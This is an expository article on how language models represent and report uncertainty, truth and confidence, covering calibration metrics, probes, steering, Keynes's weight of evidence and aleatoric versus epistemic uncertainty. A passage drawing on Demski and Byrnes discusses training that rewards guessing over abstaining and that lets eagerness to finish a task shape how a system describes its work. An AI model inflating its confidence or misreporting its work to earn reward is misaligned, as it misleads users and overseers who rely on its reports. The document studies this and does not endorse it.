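# Separate representation of uncertainty, truth and confidence in learned AI systems

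## Truth, uncertainty and confidence, and how they are measured

Uncertainty quantification is the estimation of how likely different outcomes are when some facts about a system are unknown. In work on large language models, it usually means attaching a number to an answer so that a person or program can decide whether to rely on it. The number may be low because the training text contained nothing on the subject, because the outcome depends on chance, or because the question has two meanings. A high number may mean that the answer is likely to be true, or only that the model is likely to produce it.

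*Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024) argues that a trustworthy language system needs more than a single probability distribution, because the same flat distribution can represent either differing human readings of a text or doubt about the answer itself. The case for separate representation extends that point to confidence scores and training rewards. Evidence that a single output number loses information is not evidence for the stronger claim that the network holds only one signal of this kind, since a network could hold several and still output one number.

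### From activations to token probabilities

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "DEEPSEEK", which reaches a model as pieces such as D, EEP, SEE and K. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector, so the vector after each layer is the sum of the initial vector and all the layer outputs so far at that position. Researchers call these vectors activations or hidden states.

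After the last layer the network multiplies the final vector by a matrix that has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token i a score zᵢ, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. The software draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again. An operator can divide all the scores by a number called the temperature before they are converted to probabilities. A temperature of 2 brings the two probabilities closer together, to about 0.73 and 0.27, and a temperature below 1 moves them further apart.

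Two stages of training shape these probabilities. In the first, pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that the model gives a high probability to each next token in a large body of text. The algorithm minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This loss is higher when the probabilities do not match frequencies. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If a model puts 70% on its favoured answer across a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them, moving some probability away from those answers would lower the loss, and pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement. Base models, which have only been pretrained, do tend to have accurate next-token probabilities. But they are fitted to text,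 so they also give a high probability to a false sentence that people often write.

The later stage often includes reinforcement learning. The model writes whole answers, a scorer gives each one a number called the reward, and an algorithm changes the weights to make high-reward answers more likely. The scorer may be a second model that imitates human preferences or an automatic check that marks answers right or wrong. Training with such a check is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). This objective does not require the model's probabilities to match frequencies. If one answer has the highest average reward, the best strategy is to give it all the probability. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show that the model's multiple-choice probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. In *Language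 Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues found that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected the probabilities of one such model on three tests, which suggests that training had concentrated its probabilities on the top answers more than it had disordered them.

### What each term describes

Correctness is whether an answer is true, which depends on the world and not on anything inside the model. Experiments need a stand-in for it, which can be a rule, a human or another model that decides whether a text counts as right. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this stand-in a correctness function in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, and warn that the choice of function strongly affects results, especially for free-form answers.

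Uncertainty is how widely a probability distribution spreads over the possible answers. It is usually measured in bits by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p. Confidence is an estimate of the probability that one chosen answer is correct. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the difference with the question "What is the capital of France?" Measuring uncertainty requires the probabilities of Paris, Toulouse, Lyon and the rest, while the probability of Paris alone can serve as confidence in Paris.

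Uncertainty about a question and confidence in a particular answer are different quantities, although many papers treat them as opposites, often without harm. Suppose a model gives 60% to its best answer. If a single rival holds the other 40%, the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is about 1 bit. If a hundred rivals share it equally, the entropy is about 3.6 bits, but confidence in the best answer is still 60%. Sampling can also make the two differ, which Liu and colleagues point out is common in text generation. A model may put 95% on Paris but sample Lyon, so its uncertainty about the question is low and so is its confidence in the answer the user sees. *Generating with Confidence* (2023) reports that confidence is the more reliable guide to whether a particular response is correct.

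Commitment is a model's behaviour in standing by an answer or withholding it. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) measures it by showing a model its own earlier answer and having it choose between sending that answer to a fictitious user and replacing it with "I don't know", which counts as abstention. Commitment depends on the penalty for an error as well as on confidence, since a guess with no penalty for being wrong is worth making at any odds. Reward is a number that a scorer assigns during training, and it affects the model only through the changes it causes in the weights.

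A system's epistemic state is its overall position on a claim. The system may support the claim, reject it, lack evidence about it, or have conflicting evidence.

### Four questions

The best possible prediction of a fair coin toss has a confidence of 0.5, and the entropy is exactly one bit, even though no fact about the coin is missing. This kind of uncertainty is called aleatoric. It comes from chance or from several valid answers, and more knowledge does not remove it. The estimate of one half is also firm, which a single probability cannot record but a second-order distribution (a probability distribution over probabilities) could. If a grader marks the answer "heads" against the actual toss, the reward depends on luck, so of two identical and equally well-founded answers, one can earn 1 and the other 0.

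In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for the birthday of their first author, Adam Kalai, and told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The uncertainty here is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge and that evidence, such as a birth certificate, could reduce it. A model can't infer a birthday from patterns in other facts, so it can't learn the date if the training text leaves it out. If probability were spread evenly over 365 days, confidence in any date would be under 0.3% and entropy would be about 8.5 bits. Three different dates in three tries are consistent with a wide spread like this, yet the model gave a date each time. A model can therefore commit to an answer even when its confidence in that answer is low.

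The question "What is the capital of Georgia?" has two correct answers, Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the American state. A model that has learned both facts might split its probability evenly between them, which gives the same one bit of entropy as for the coin. The uncertainty is about which Georgia the asker meant. Liu and colleagues class such cases as aleatoric, because even a perfect model could not resolve the ambiguity from the prompt. The label fits a little awkwardly, since a clarifying question would resolve it. Whether an answer is correct also depends on which Georgia is meant, and a grader whose key lists only Atlanta would mark Tbilisi wrong even though it is true of the country.

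Suppose a model is asked what share of their brain people use, and it firmly answers "ten per cent" every time because its training text often repeats that myth. Its uncertainty is low and its confidence and commitment are high, but the answer is false. All the signals inside the system agree, so the error can be found only by checking the answer against the facts. Kalai and colleagues list errors copied from training text among the causes of false output. They add that later training removes some common misconceptions, so a current model may well answer this question correctly.

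### Four readouts of confidence

**Answer probability** is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer, each given the ones before:

P(answer | question) = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(last token)

The product of token probabilities shrinks as an answer gets longer, whether or not the answer is right. Three tokens at 0.9 each give 0.73, and ten give 0.35. For this reason, Mao, Venkat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence over Time*, consider the raw product unsuitable for long reasoning. Probability is also split among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Multiple-choice letters avoid both problems, but softmax makes the options' probabilities add up to 100% even if all of them are wrong. *Rethinking the Uncertainty* (2024) gives a similar example, in which an image classifier trained only on cats and dogs confidently labels a bird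 as one of them.

**P(True)** comes from Kadavath and colleagues. The prompt repeats the question, adds the model's own answer as a "proposed answer", and asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the token for (A). Without additions to the prompt, the method worked poorly in the 2022 models, which gave values near 50% for typical answers. Adding worked examples brought the values closer to actual accuracy. Showing the model five of its sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, mostly on tasks with short answers.

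**Stated confidence** is what the model writes when asked how sure it is. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) includes a prompt for a one-sentence answer followed by a score between 0 and 100, which a script extracts. Because this readout needs no access to probabilities, it is the only one of the four that works from a single ordinary reply of a closed commercial system. But the model generates the score as text, token by token, like the rest of its reply.

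**Agreement among repeated samples** is the share of a model's answers to one question that match the most common answer. Nakkiran and colleagues draw 50 responses at temperature 1 and group those that mean the same, often using a second language model. If 35 of the 50 mean "Paris", confidence is 0.7. This estimates the answer's total probability across all wordings, but it requires 50 runs. In their tests, agreement matched accuracy well for base models that answered directly. When base models reasoned step by step through grade-school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right although it had only a weak plurality, so agreement understated its reliability.

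The coin example shows that the four readouts measure different things. Answer probability and agreement measure how likely the model is to *write* an answer. A model that habitually writes "heads" could score near 1 on both, while its P(True) and stated confidence stay at a sensible 50%. How often a model writes an answer is a good measure of confidence only to the extent that it tracks whether the answer is true. For the brain myth, all four readouts could be high, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

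### Calibration and discrimination

Scoring a readout requires many answers. A readout is calibrated if its confidence matches how often the answers are right, so that answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. It discriminates if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. The table shows ten invented answers, six of them correct, with confidence scores from three imaginary methods.

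| Answer | Correct? | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | yes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | yes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 4 | yes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 5 | no | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 6 | yes | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 7 | yes | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 8 | no | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 9 | no | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 10 | no | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| **ECE** (lower is better) | | 0.15 | 0 | 0.38 |
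| **Brier score** (lower is better) | | 0.225 | 0.24 | 0.262 |
| **AUROC** (higher is better) | | 0.71 | 0.5 | 1 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Under method A, four of the five answers at 0.9 are right, a gap of 0.1, and two of the five at 0.6 are right, a gap of 0.2, so the ECE is 0.15. The result can depend on the choice of bins. For example, putting all of method C's answers in one wide bin would lower the method's ECE from 0.38 to 0.26 without changing any scores.

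AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The ten answers form 24 such pairs. Method A ranks 12 of them correctly, ties on 10 and reverses 2, which gives an AUROC of 17/24, or 0.71. Method B gives every answer the same score, so it is perfectly calibrated but its scores don't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Method C scores every correct answer above every wrong one but is badly overconfident about the wrong ones.

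The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. It responds to both qualities. A constant 0.5 would score 0.25, so method C does worse than a method that never commits to anything, despite its perfect ranking. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that the best expected score comes from reporting one's real probability. If an answer is correct with probability p and the report is q, the expected score is

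p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

and the first term vanishes only at q = p. The second term is what no honesty or skill can remove. For coin tosses it is 0.25, and an ideal forecaster of coins would also have an AUROC of 0.5, so a poor score on either measure does not by itself show that a model misjudges its own knowledge.

Poor calibration is often easier to fix than poor discrimination. As Kumaran notes, rescaling the scores doesn't change AUROC as long as their order is preserved. Someone with enough marked answers could relabel method C's 0.9 as 1 and its 0.8 as 0, which would bring its ECE and Brier score to zero. No relabelling would help method B, whose scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. Calibration also describes groups of answers rather than individual ones, so a model that is right on 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence is still wrong on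 one in twenty, and the brain myth may be among them.

### Probes, directions and steering

A linear probe uses a model's activations, unlike the readouts above, which use its output. Researchers run the model on many labelled texts, save the hidden state h at one layer and one token, and fit a list of weights w so that the weighted sum w·h predicts the label. Fitting the probe does not change the model. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, had models answer each question 50 times, recorded the share of correct answers, and fitted a regression that predicts this share from the activations. Researchers have to test a probe on questions they did not use to fit it, since among thousands of dimensions some will match almost any label by chance.

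The weights of a probe form a vector in the same space as the activations, so they define a direction, and moving a hidden state along it raises the probe's score. Another way to find a direction is to subtract the average hidden state for false answers from the average for true answers. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) explain in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* why the two methods give different directions. The mean difference does not account for how much the examples vary within each class, whereas a good probe gives less weight to the axes along which they vary most.

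The cosine similarity of two directions is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B has hidden states of 4,096 numbers, and two random directions in a space of that size usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. Two probes at right angles are therefore no more aligned than expected by chance, but their scores can still be correlated if the activations vary jointly along both directions.

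Steering tests whether adding a multiple of a vector to a model's activations during text generation changes its behaviour. Miao and Ungar used a mean difference as their vector, subtracting the average activation under low stated confidence from the average under high stated confidence. On mathematics problems, adding this vector at three quarters of the typical activation length raised Llama's average stated confidence from 45% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18%. Strong steering can have many other effects, so Sadeghi and Becker compare directions at an equal side effect on neutral sentences. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. Steering also fails on some inputs or has the opposite of the intended effect. *Understanding Unreliability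 of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), which covers 36 datasets, attributes much of this variation to how well the two classes separate along the mean difference.

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network small enough to check by hand. It takes three numbers i, j and k and computes the hidden values i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies the second value and gives the others a weight of zero. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first hidden value, yet changing that value never alters the output. In large models, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that removing features the probe shared with the model flipped the model's output substantially more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on. *Open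 Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions can then test. A probe that predicts correctness therefore does not prove that the model's stated confidence, or its decision to abstain, draws on the same information. Steering gives causal evidence that a push along a direction can change behaviour, but the model may not rely on that direction when it is not being steered.

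## The argument that one number conflates different states of knowledge

A fair coin toss and a question about the capital of Georgia, which could mean the country or the US state, can both produce a probability of one half, but only the second calls for a clarifying question. The argument against single confidence scores is that different states of knowledge can produce the same number yet call for different responses, such as looking something up, asking for clarification, hedging or abstaining. A system that receives only the number therefore can't always choose well among them.

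Suppose two states of knowledge both lead a system to report 0.5, but the best response to each is different. Any fixed rule for acting on the report alone will treat them alike, so it will be wrong for at least one of them. A different rule can't fix this, although other information, such as the wording of the question, may help. The later decimals of the score could encode which state the system is in, but then the score would no longer be just a probability. The argument doesn't show how often different states produce the same score or how much harm this does.

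Different states of knowledge can easily produce the same number. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes a system that checks scientific claims by scoring how strongly the evidence supports each condition of a claim and how strongly it contradicts it. Confidence depends on the difference between the two scores. Both scores are near 0 when there is no relevant evidence, and both might be 0.9 when there is strong evidence on each side. The difference is about zero in either case, though the paper acknowledges that the first state is ignorance and the second is disagreement. Averaging has a similar effect. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the example of an ensemble, a group of networks trained for the same task. If ten networks each assign 50% to both of two classes, the average for each class is 50%. The average is also 50% if five networks are certain of one class and five of the other.

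*Generated Context versus Governed State* (2026) lists four situations that medical software might summarise as "no known allergies": nobody recorded an answer, the patient reported having none, a test came back negative, or the allergy list was not accessible from that system. Each justifies a different clinical action. The summary is a phrase, but it loses information in the same way as a number. In robotics, *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) pairs different problems with different responses: asking for clarification when an instruction is ambiguous, observing further when the effect of an action is in doubt, and using a different skill when a plan is infeasible. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in software agents, where a score can flag a risky output without indicating which remedy fits.

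Unlu (2026) tried to measure the effect in *Don't Start What You Can't Finish*, using 32 tasks divided into eight families of four variants. In one family, the model had a table of revenue for three quarters. It could answer a question about net revenue in the second quarter, but a question about "revenue" was ambiguous because the table listed both gross and net figures. A request to update a spreadsheet required access that the model lacked, and a question about the fourth quarter had no answer in the table. Under an ordinary prompt, the model went ahead with 10 of the 24 tasks that it should not have attempted yet. When the prompt listed four actions (answer, clarify, request support, abstain), it chose the right one for 22 of the 24. When it also had to give a confidence score from 0 to 100, it never went ahead wrongly, but it chose the right action for only 14.

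This is weak evidence for the argument. Unlu tested one model, in a session that also contained the correct labels, and treats the results as upper bounds on ability. The confidence prompt also listed the same four actions, so it added a score to the categories instead of replacing them. The lower result may reflect how this model reacted to that prompt. A cleaner case needs two states with exactly equal probabilities and best responses that can be calculated.

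### Two coins and the value of a toss

Take two coins, one unfamiliar and one well tested. A Beta distribution can represent belief about each coin's bias p, its long-run share of heads. It is a second-order distribution, with two parameters a and b and a density proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

The probability of heads on the next toss is the mean of this distribution, a / (a + b). Each observed head adds 1 to a, and each tail adds 1 to b.

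The belief about the unfamiliar coin is Beta(1,1), under which every bias is equally likely. The belief about the tested coin is Beta(100,100), the result of updating Beta(1,1) on 99 heads and 99 tails. It puts about 95% of the probability on biases between 0.43 and 0.57. Under both beliefs, the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5.

An optional bet on either coin wins one unit on heads and loses one on tails. The expected gain is 2 × P(heads) − 1, which is zero for both coins. If the bettor can watch one toss first, the coins are no longer equivalent.

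| | Unfamiliar coin, Beta(1,1) | Tested coin, Beta(100,100) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of heads after one head | 2/3, or 0.667 | 101/201, or 0.502 |
| Expected gain from betting after one head | 1/3, or 0.333 | 1/201, or 0.005 |
| Value of seeing one toss first | 1/6, or 0.167 | 1/402, or 0.0025 |
| Value of learning the exact bias first | 0.25 | 0.028 |

Seeing a toss is valuable because the bettor can then decline the bet. Half the time the toss is heads, and the bettor accepts and expects to gain the amount in the third row. If it is tails, the bettor declines and gains nothing. The value of seeing the toss is therefore half the figure in the third row. For any belief of the form Beta(n,n), this value is 1/(4n + 2), which shrinks as evidence accumulates.

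How much a bettor loses by not knowing which coin is which depends on the price of a toss. Suppose the two coins are equally common and a toss costs 0.1 units. A bettor who can tell them apart pays only for the unfamiliar coin and gains 0.033 units per bet on average. A bettor who sees only "0.5" would lose money by always paying, so the best rule is never to pay, which gains nothing. If a toss costs 0.01 units, always paying gains only 0.005 units less per bet on average than telling the coins apart. A single number can therefore be adequate in practice when checking is cheap enough to do every time.

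### Weight of evidence

Philosophers made this distinction long before machine learning. In *The Probability of Induction* (1878), Charles Sanders Peirce argued that a proper statement of belief needs two numbers, one for the probability and one for the amount of knowledge behind it. The economist John Maynard Keynes developed the idea in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) under the name "weight". On his account, probability depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, and weight on the total amount of relevant evidence. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. In the coin example, the 198 additional tosses added a lot of weight but did not change the probability.

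Keynes's example uses two urns. One contains black and white balls in equal numbers, and the other contains them in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half for each urn, but the argument has more weight for the first. Peden (2018) keeps Keynes's phrase "weight of argument" because lawyers use "weight of evidence" for the balance of evidence about guilt, which Keynes wanted to separate from weight.

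A narrower second-order distribution indicates more weight in the case of the two coins, but Keynes warned that more evidence does not always narrow the range of likely values. Suppose belief about a third coin is Beta(1,9), so that heads has a probability of 0.1. One surprising head adds evidence and changes this to Beta(2,9), but the standard deviation of the bias rises from 0.09 to 0.11. A probability and a spread therefore give more information than a probability alone, but the spread does not measure the amount of evidence.

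Keynes doubted whether weight had much practical significance, and found it hard to think of a clear case in which a decision should depend on weight as well as probability. He accepted that the best action is often to learn more when knowledge is slight and can grow, but he could find no principle for when to stop. For the optional bet, the value of information provides one: a bettor should keep gathering information while the expected improvement in the decision exceeds the cost. A bettor who considers only one toss at a time can stop too early, since one toss of the tested coin is worth 0.0025 units but knowing its exact bias is worth 0.028. On this view, weight matters because it affects how much a further observation could change the choice, and a bettor need not prefer well-supported probabilities for their own sake.

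The philosopher James Joyce, in *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005), distinguishes the balance and weight of evidence from its specificity, which is how well the evidence discriminates between a claim and its alternatives. Greater weight tends to make a probability more stable. With a lot of evidence, belief concentrates on a few possible chances, so the next observation moves the probability only a little, as with the tested coin.

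When evidence is unspecific, Joyce represents belief by a set of probability functions rather than a single one. The unfamiliar coin shows why this is attractive. Beta(1,1) seems neutral, but Beta(0.5,0.5) is just as symmetrical and also gives heads a probability of 0.5. After one head, the first gives 0.667 and the second gives 0.75, and someone who knows nothing about the coin has no obvious reason to choose one over the other. But sets have a problem that *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* calls inertia and attributes to Roger White and Aron Vallinder. If the set contains every Beta distribution, some members still give heads a probability near zero even after a thousand heads in a row, because they started with an enormous value of b. The evidence has barely narrowed the set's range of probabilities. A good representation of ignorance must therefore also allow evidence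 to reduce that ignorance.

### The same argument about reward

Training can conflate states of knowledge too. Suppose an automatic check gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On a question with four options, a model that picks at random scores 1 a quarter of the time, and the training algorithm then receives the same number as it would if the model had known the answer.

Repetition partly solves the problem, because over many attempts the guesser averages 0.25 and the model that knows the answer averages 1. *The Credit Assignment Problem* (Abram Demski, 2019) describes how policy-gradient methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms, depend on such averaging. They make rewarded actions more likely, including some that deserved no credit, and the errors cancel over many trials. Demski suspects that this works only if the learner keeps returning to similar situations.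 If a question has a fixed answer, rewarding a lucky guess can also teach the model a true fact.

An average reward can also conflate different states of knowledge. A random guess among four options and a well-founded prediction of an event with a 25% chance both receive 0.25 on average. If abstaining receives 0, the same as an error, the reward favours guessing over admitting ignorance, which is one way training could raise confidence without adding knowledge.

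Demski's essay also proposes, more radically, that part of an agent should not learn from reward at all. Steven Byrnes, in *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), illustrates the reason with a man called Ned, whose whole brain learns by a single rule. Whenever Ned gets a strong bad signal, the rule adjusts connections throughout his brain to make that signal less likely in similar situations. Ned goes camping in the outback and wakes to see a huge spider running towards him. The rule makes camping less appealing to him, as intended. It also makes him less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system less likely to classify such a shape as a spider. These last two changes reduce the bad signal by making him worse informed.

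Byrnes calls this wishful thinking and relays Demski's way of avoiding it. Demski divides an agent into an instrumental part, which learns to get more reward, and an epistemic part, which must not learn that way. His model is actor-critic learning, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts how much reward will follow. The critic learns to predict accurately, so it gains nothing by overestimating the reward. Demski adds that the two parts receive different feedback. The outcome of an event shows the epistemic part what it should have predicted, but the result of an action does not show the instrumental part what the alternatives would have earned.

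Separate signals can also help when two decisions need opposite incentives. In another of Byrnes's examples, a young bird learning to sing needs more reward for a better song when it controls its notes, but when it decides how to spend its time, practice should be more rewarding the *worse* it sings. Byrnes reports that bird brains use separate signals for these decisions. He expects that a safe AI system would need one reward for making plans and another for choosing what to tell people, so that eagerness to finish a task does not affect how honestly it describes the work. He offers this as an intuition and has no specific design.

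Demski presents his account as conjecture, and he dislikes the strict division. An agent has practical reasons to predict important things first and limit the computation it spends on the rest, but letting those reasons into the epistemic part risks corrupting it. In the story of Ned, the bad signal comes from Ned's own perception of the spider, so misperceiving the spider reduces the signal. Some training lacks this feature. If an outside checker compares a model's answer with a key, misreading the question will usually lower the reward. The danger of wishful thinking is greatest when a system's own assessment feeds into its reward, or when the scorer responds to appearances, such as a rater who prefers answers that sound confident.

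### Where a single probability is enough

A defender of confidence scores can reply that a single final decision requires only one probability. This is true of the optional bet without a preliminary toss, where the expected gain depends only on the mean of the Beta distribution, so the difference between the coins has no effect. The choice between answering and abstaining can have the same form. If a correct answer gains 1 unit, an error loses c units and abstaining earns 0, answering is best when the probability of being correct is above c / (1 + c). With a loss of 3 units for an error, the threshold is 0.75, so answering is best at a probability of 0.8, whether that estimate is well-founded or tentative.

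Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) prove a more general version in *From Predictions to Decisions*. They consider a decision whose reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the outcomes being predicted. An agent that acts on an approximate prediction loses at most √(2d) in expected reward, where d is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the approximation is from the ideal prediction given the data. If d is 0.02, the loss is at most 0.2, and the loss approaches zero as d does.

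The defence fails when the available actions include gathering evidence, as the preliminary toss showed, and when a payoff depends on several outcomes together. Wen and colleagues give the example of a service that recommends two films to a viewer who belongs to one of two equally likely types. One type will almost certainly like the first film and dislike the second, and the other type will almost certainly do the reverse. A third and a fourth film each have a 73% chance of pleasing one type and a 50% chance of pleasing the other. Individually, the third and fourth films are better choices, because the viewer has about a 62% chance of liking each of them, compared with 50% for each of the first two. But the viewer will almost certainly like at least one of the first two films, while there is a more than 10% chance that the viewer will like neither the third nor the fourth.

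The film example points to a second reply, that probability theory already contains the missing information. A marginal prediction gives the probability of one outcome, and a joint prediction gives the probability of several outcomes occurring together. The two coins have identical marginal predictions, but the probability of ten heads in a row is about 9% for the unfamiliar coin and about 0.12% for the tested one. The run is much more likely with the unfamiliar coin because that coin may be strongly biased towards heads. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) makes the same point about image classifiers, whose marginal predictions do not distinguish an ambiguous image from a lack of training data.

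This reply is correct. Reducing a richer distribution to one probability loses the information. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) describes this step in Bayesian prediction, which averages the forecasts of many hypotheses, each weighted by its probability. The average is a sound forecast of the next outcome, but it no longer shows how much the hypotheses disagreed. The remedy can therefore stay within probability theory, by reporting or testing more of the distribution.

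However, common tests score only the summary. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) compared methods on single predictions and on sets of ten, and found a clear difference in performance on the sets of ten. *Epistemic Neural Networks* added a small network designed to help with joint predictions to an image classifier, and the quality of the classifier's single predictions barely changed. A developer who measured only single predictions would see little reason to add the network.

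A joint distribution also has to cover the right variables. A distribution over any number of coin tosses contains nothing about which coin the asker had in mind. For the question about Georgia, the system would need probabilities for the answer and for what the asker meant, and only the latter would show that a clarifying question is worthwhile.

### Reports, training signals and internal representation

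The argument so far has concerned only the reports a system gives and the rewards it receives. It does not show that the network holds only one signal internally, since the network could store the number of heads and tails for each coin and still output 0.5 for both.

Training a network on a single reward does not limit it to a single variable. Byrnes grants that evolution, viewed as one long process that rewards only reproductive success, produced brains with many specialised subsystems, but he objects to using one reward to train every part of a brain during its lifetime. Demski explains that in artificial networks, backpropagation turns feedback on the whole system into local updates. It computes how changing each weight would affect the overall result, so one number at the output can lead to millions of different adjustments.

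Some tasks even favour a richer internal state. Suppose a network plays the betting game repeatedly, can pay to watch tosses, and receives its winnings as its only reward. The best policy depends on how many heads and tails it has seen, so training favours networks that keep track of both, although neither count is part of the reward. Wen and colleagues prove a related result for an agent that updates its knowledge step by step from a stream of data. To perform well, it must retain a significant part of the information in the joint predictions, even if its score depends only on marginal ones. These results describe what good performance requires, but they do not guarantee that training will produce it. Training would not favour keeping this extra information in a network that makes only single bets and cannot watch tosses first or learn later.

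The argument therefore contains two claims, which need different evidence. The first is that reports and training signals discard distinctions that some decisions need when they reduce several states of knowledge to one number. The coin example shows that this can happen, but how often it matters depends on the task and the consequences of errors. The second claim is that a network has no separate internal signals for those states. Examples of two states with the same output cannot establish this, because the network may represent the difference internally and lose it only at the output.

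Likewise, a more detailed report does not prove that the network has more than one signal. *From Scalars to Tensors* (2026) asked language models for separate scores for truth, indeterminacy and falsity, and a description of what the scores left out. It found that even three scores could fail to distinguish ignorance, paradox and contingency. It also considered the objection that the models filled in the extra fields only because the prompt requested them. A model could, in principle, compute all of its scores from one internal quantity. To test whether a model represents these states separately, researchers have to compare cases with the same output number, look for differences in the activations, and then alter those activations to see whether the model changes its decision to ask, search or abstain.

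## Separating ignorance from chance

In the two-coin example, the uncertainty about the tested coin is almost entirely aleatoric, but much of the uncertainty about the unfamiliar coin is epistemic. To keep chance and ignorance apart, a system needs a second layer of belief about how far its probability might be off.

Whether an outcome counts as chance depends on the information available. Someone with a slow-motion camera might be able to predict a toss while the coin is in the air, but the result is random for a person who has to bet beforehand. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) counts a lack of informative inputs among the sources of aleatoric uncertainty. Once the inputs are fixed, each case has a true probability, even if nobody knows it. Epistemic uncertainty has no such true value, because it depends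 on the learner. A learner that considers a wider range of hypotheses will be less certain after seeing the same data.

### Two ways to split the uncertainty about a coin

Let Y be 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let p be the coin's bias. The variance of Y splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

The first part is the variance a toss would still have if someone revealed the bias, averaged over the biases the bettor considers possible. This is the aleatoric part. The second part is the variance of the belief about the bias, and it is epistemic. Entropy splits in a similar way. If H(p) is the entropy of a coin with bias p, and p̄ is the mean of the belief, then

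H(p̄) = E[H(p)] + (H(p̄) − E[H(p)])

The term in brackets is the mutual information between the toss and the bias, which is the average number of bits by which learning the bias would reduce uncertainty about the toss.

| | Unfamiliar coin, Beta(1,1) | Tested coin, Beta(100,100) |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Aleatoric part | 0.167 | 0.2488 |
| Epistemic part | 0.083 | 0.0012 |
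| Total entropy (bits) | 1 | 1 |
| Aleatoric part | 0.721 | 0.9964 |
| Epistemic part | 0.279 | 0.0036 |

Both splits rank the coins as expected. The epistemic part measures how much learning a coin's bias would help to predict the next toss, which is not the same as ignorance in the everyday sense. Suppose a bettor knows that a third coin has either two heads or two tails, and thinks both equally likely. All of the variance and the whole bit of entropy are then epistemic, although the bettor has excluded almost every bias that Beta(1,1) allows.

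Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules*, generalise this idea. For any proper scoring rule, they define epistemic uncertainty as how much a forecaster's score would be expected to improve if they learned the true probability before forecasting. The logarithmic score gives the entropy split, and the Brier score gives the variance split, up to a constant factor. A rule that counts only whether the most likely answer was right measures doubt about which answer to choose. Under this rule, a forecaster who is sure that a coin's probability of heads is above one half, but unsure of its exact value, has no epistemic uncertainty, because heads is the best prediction whatever the value is.

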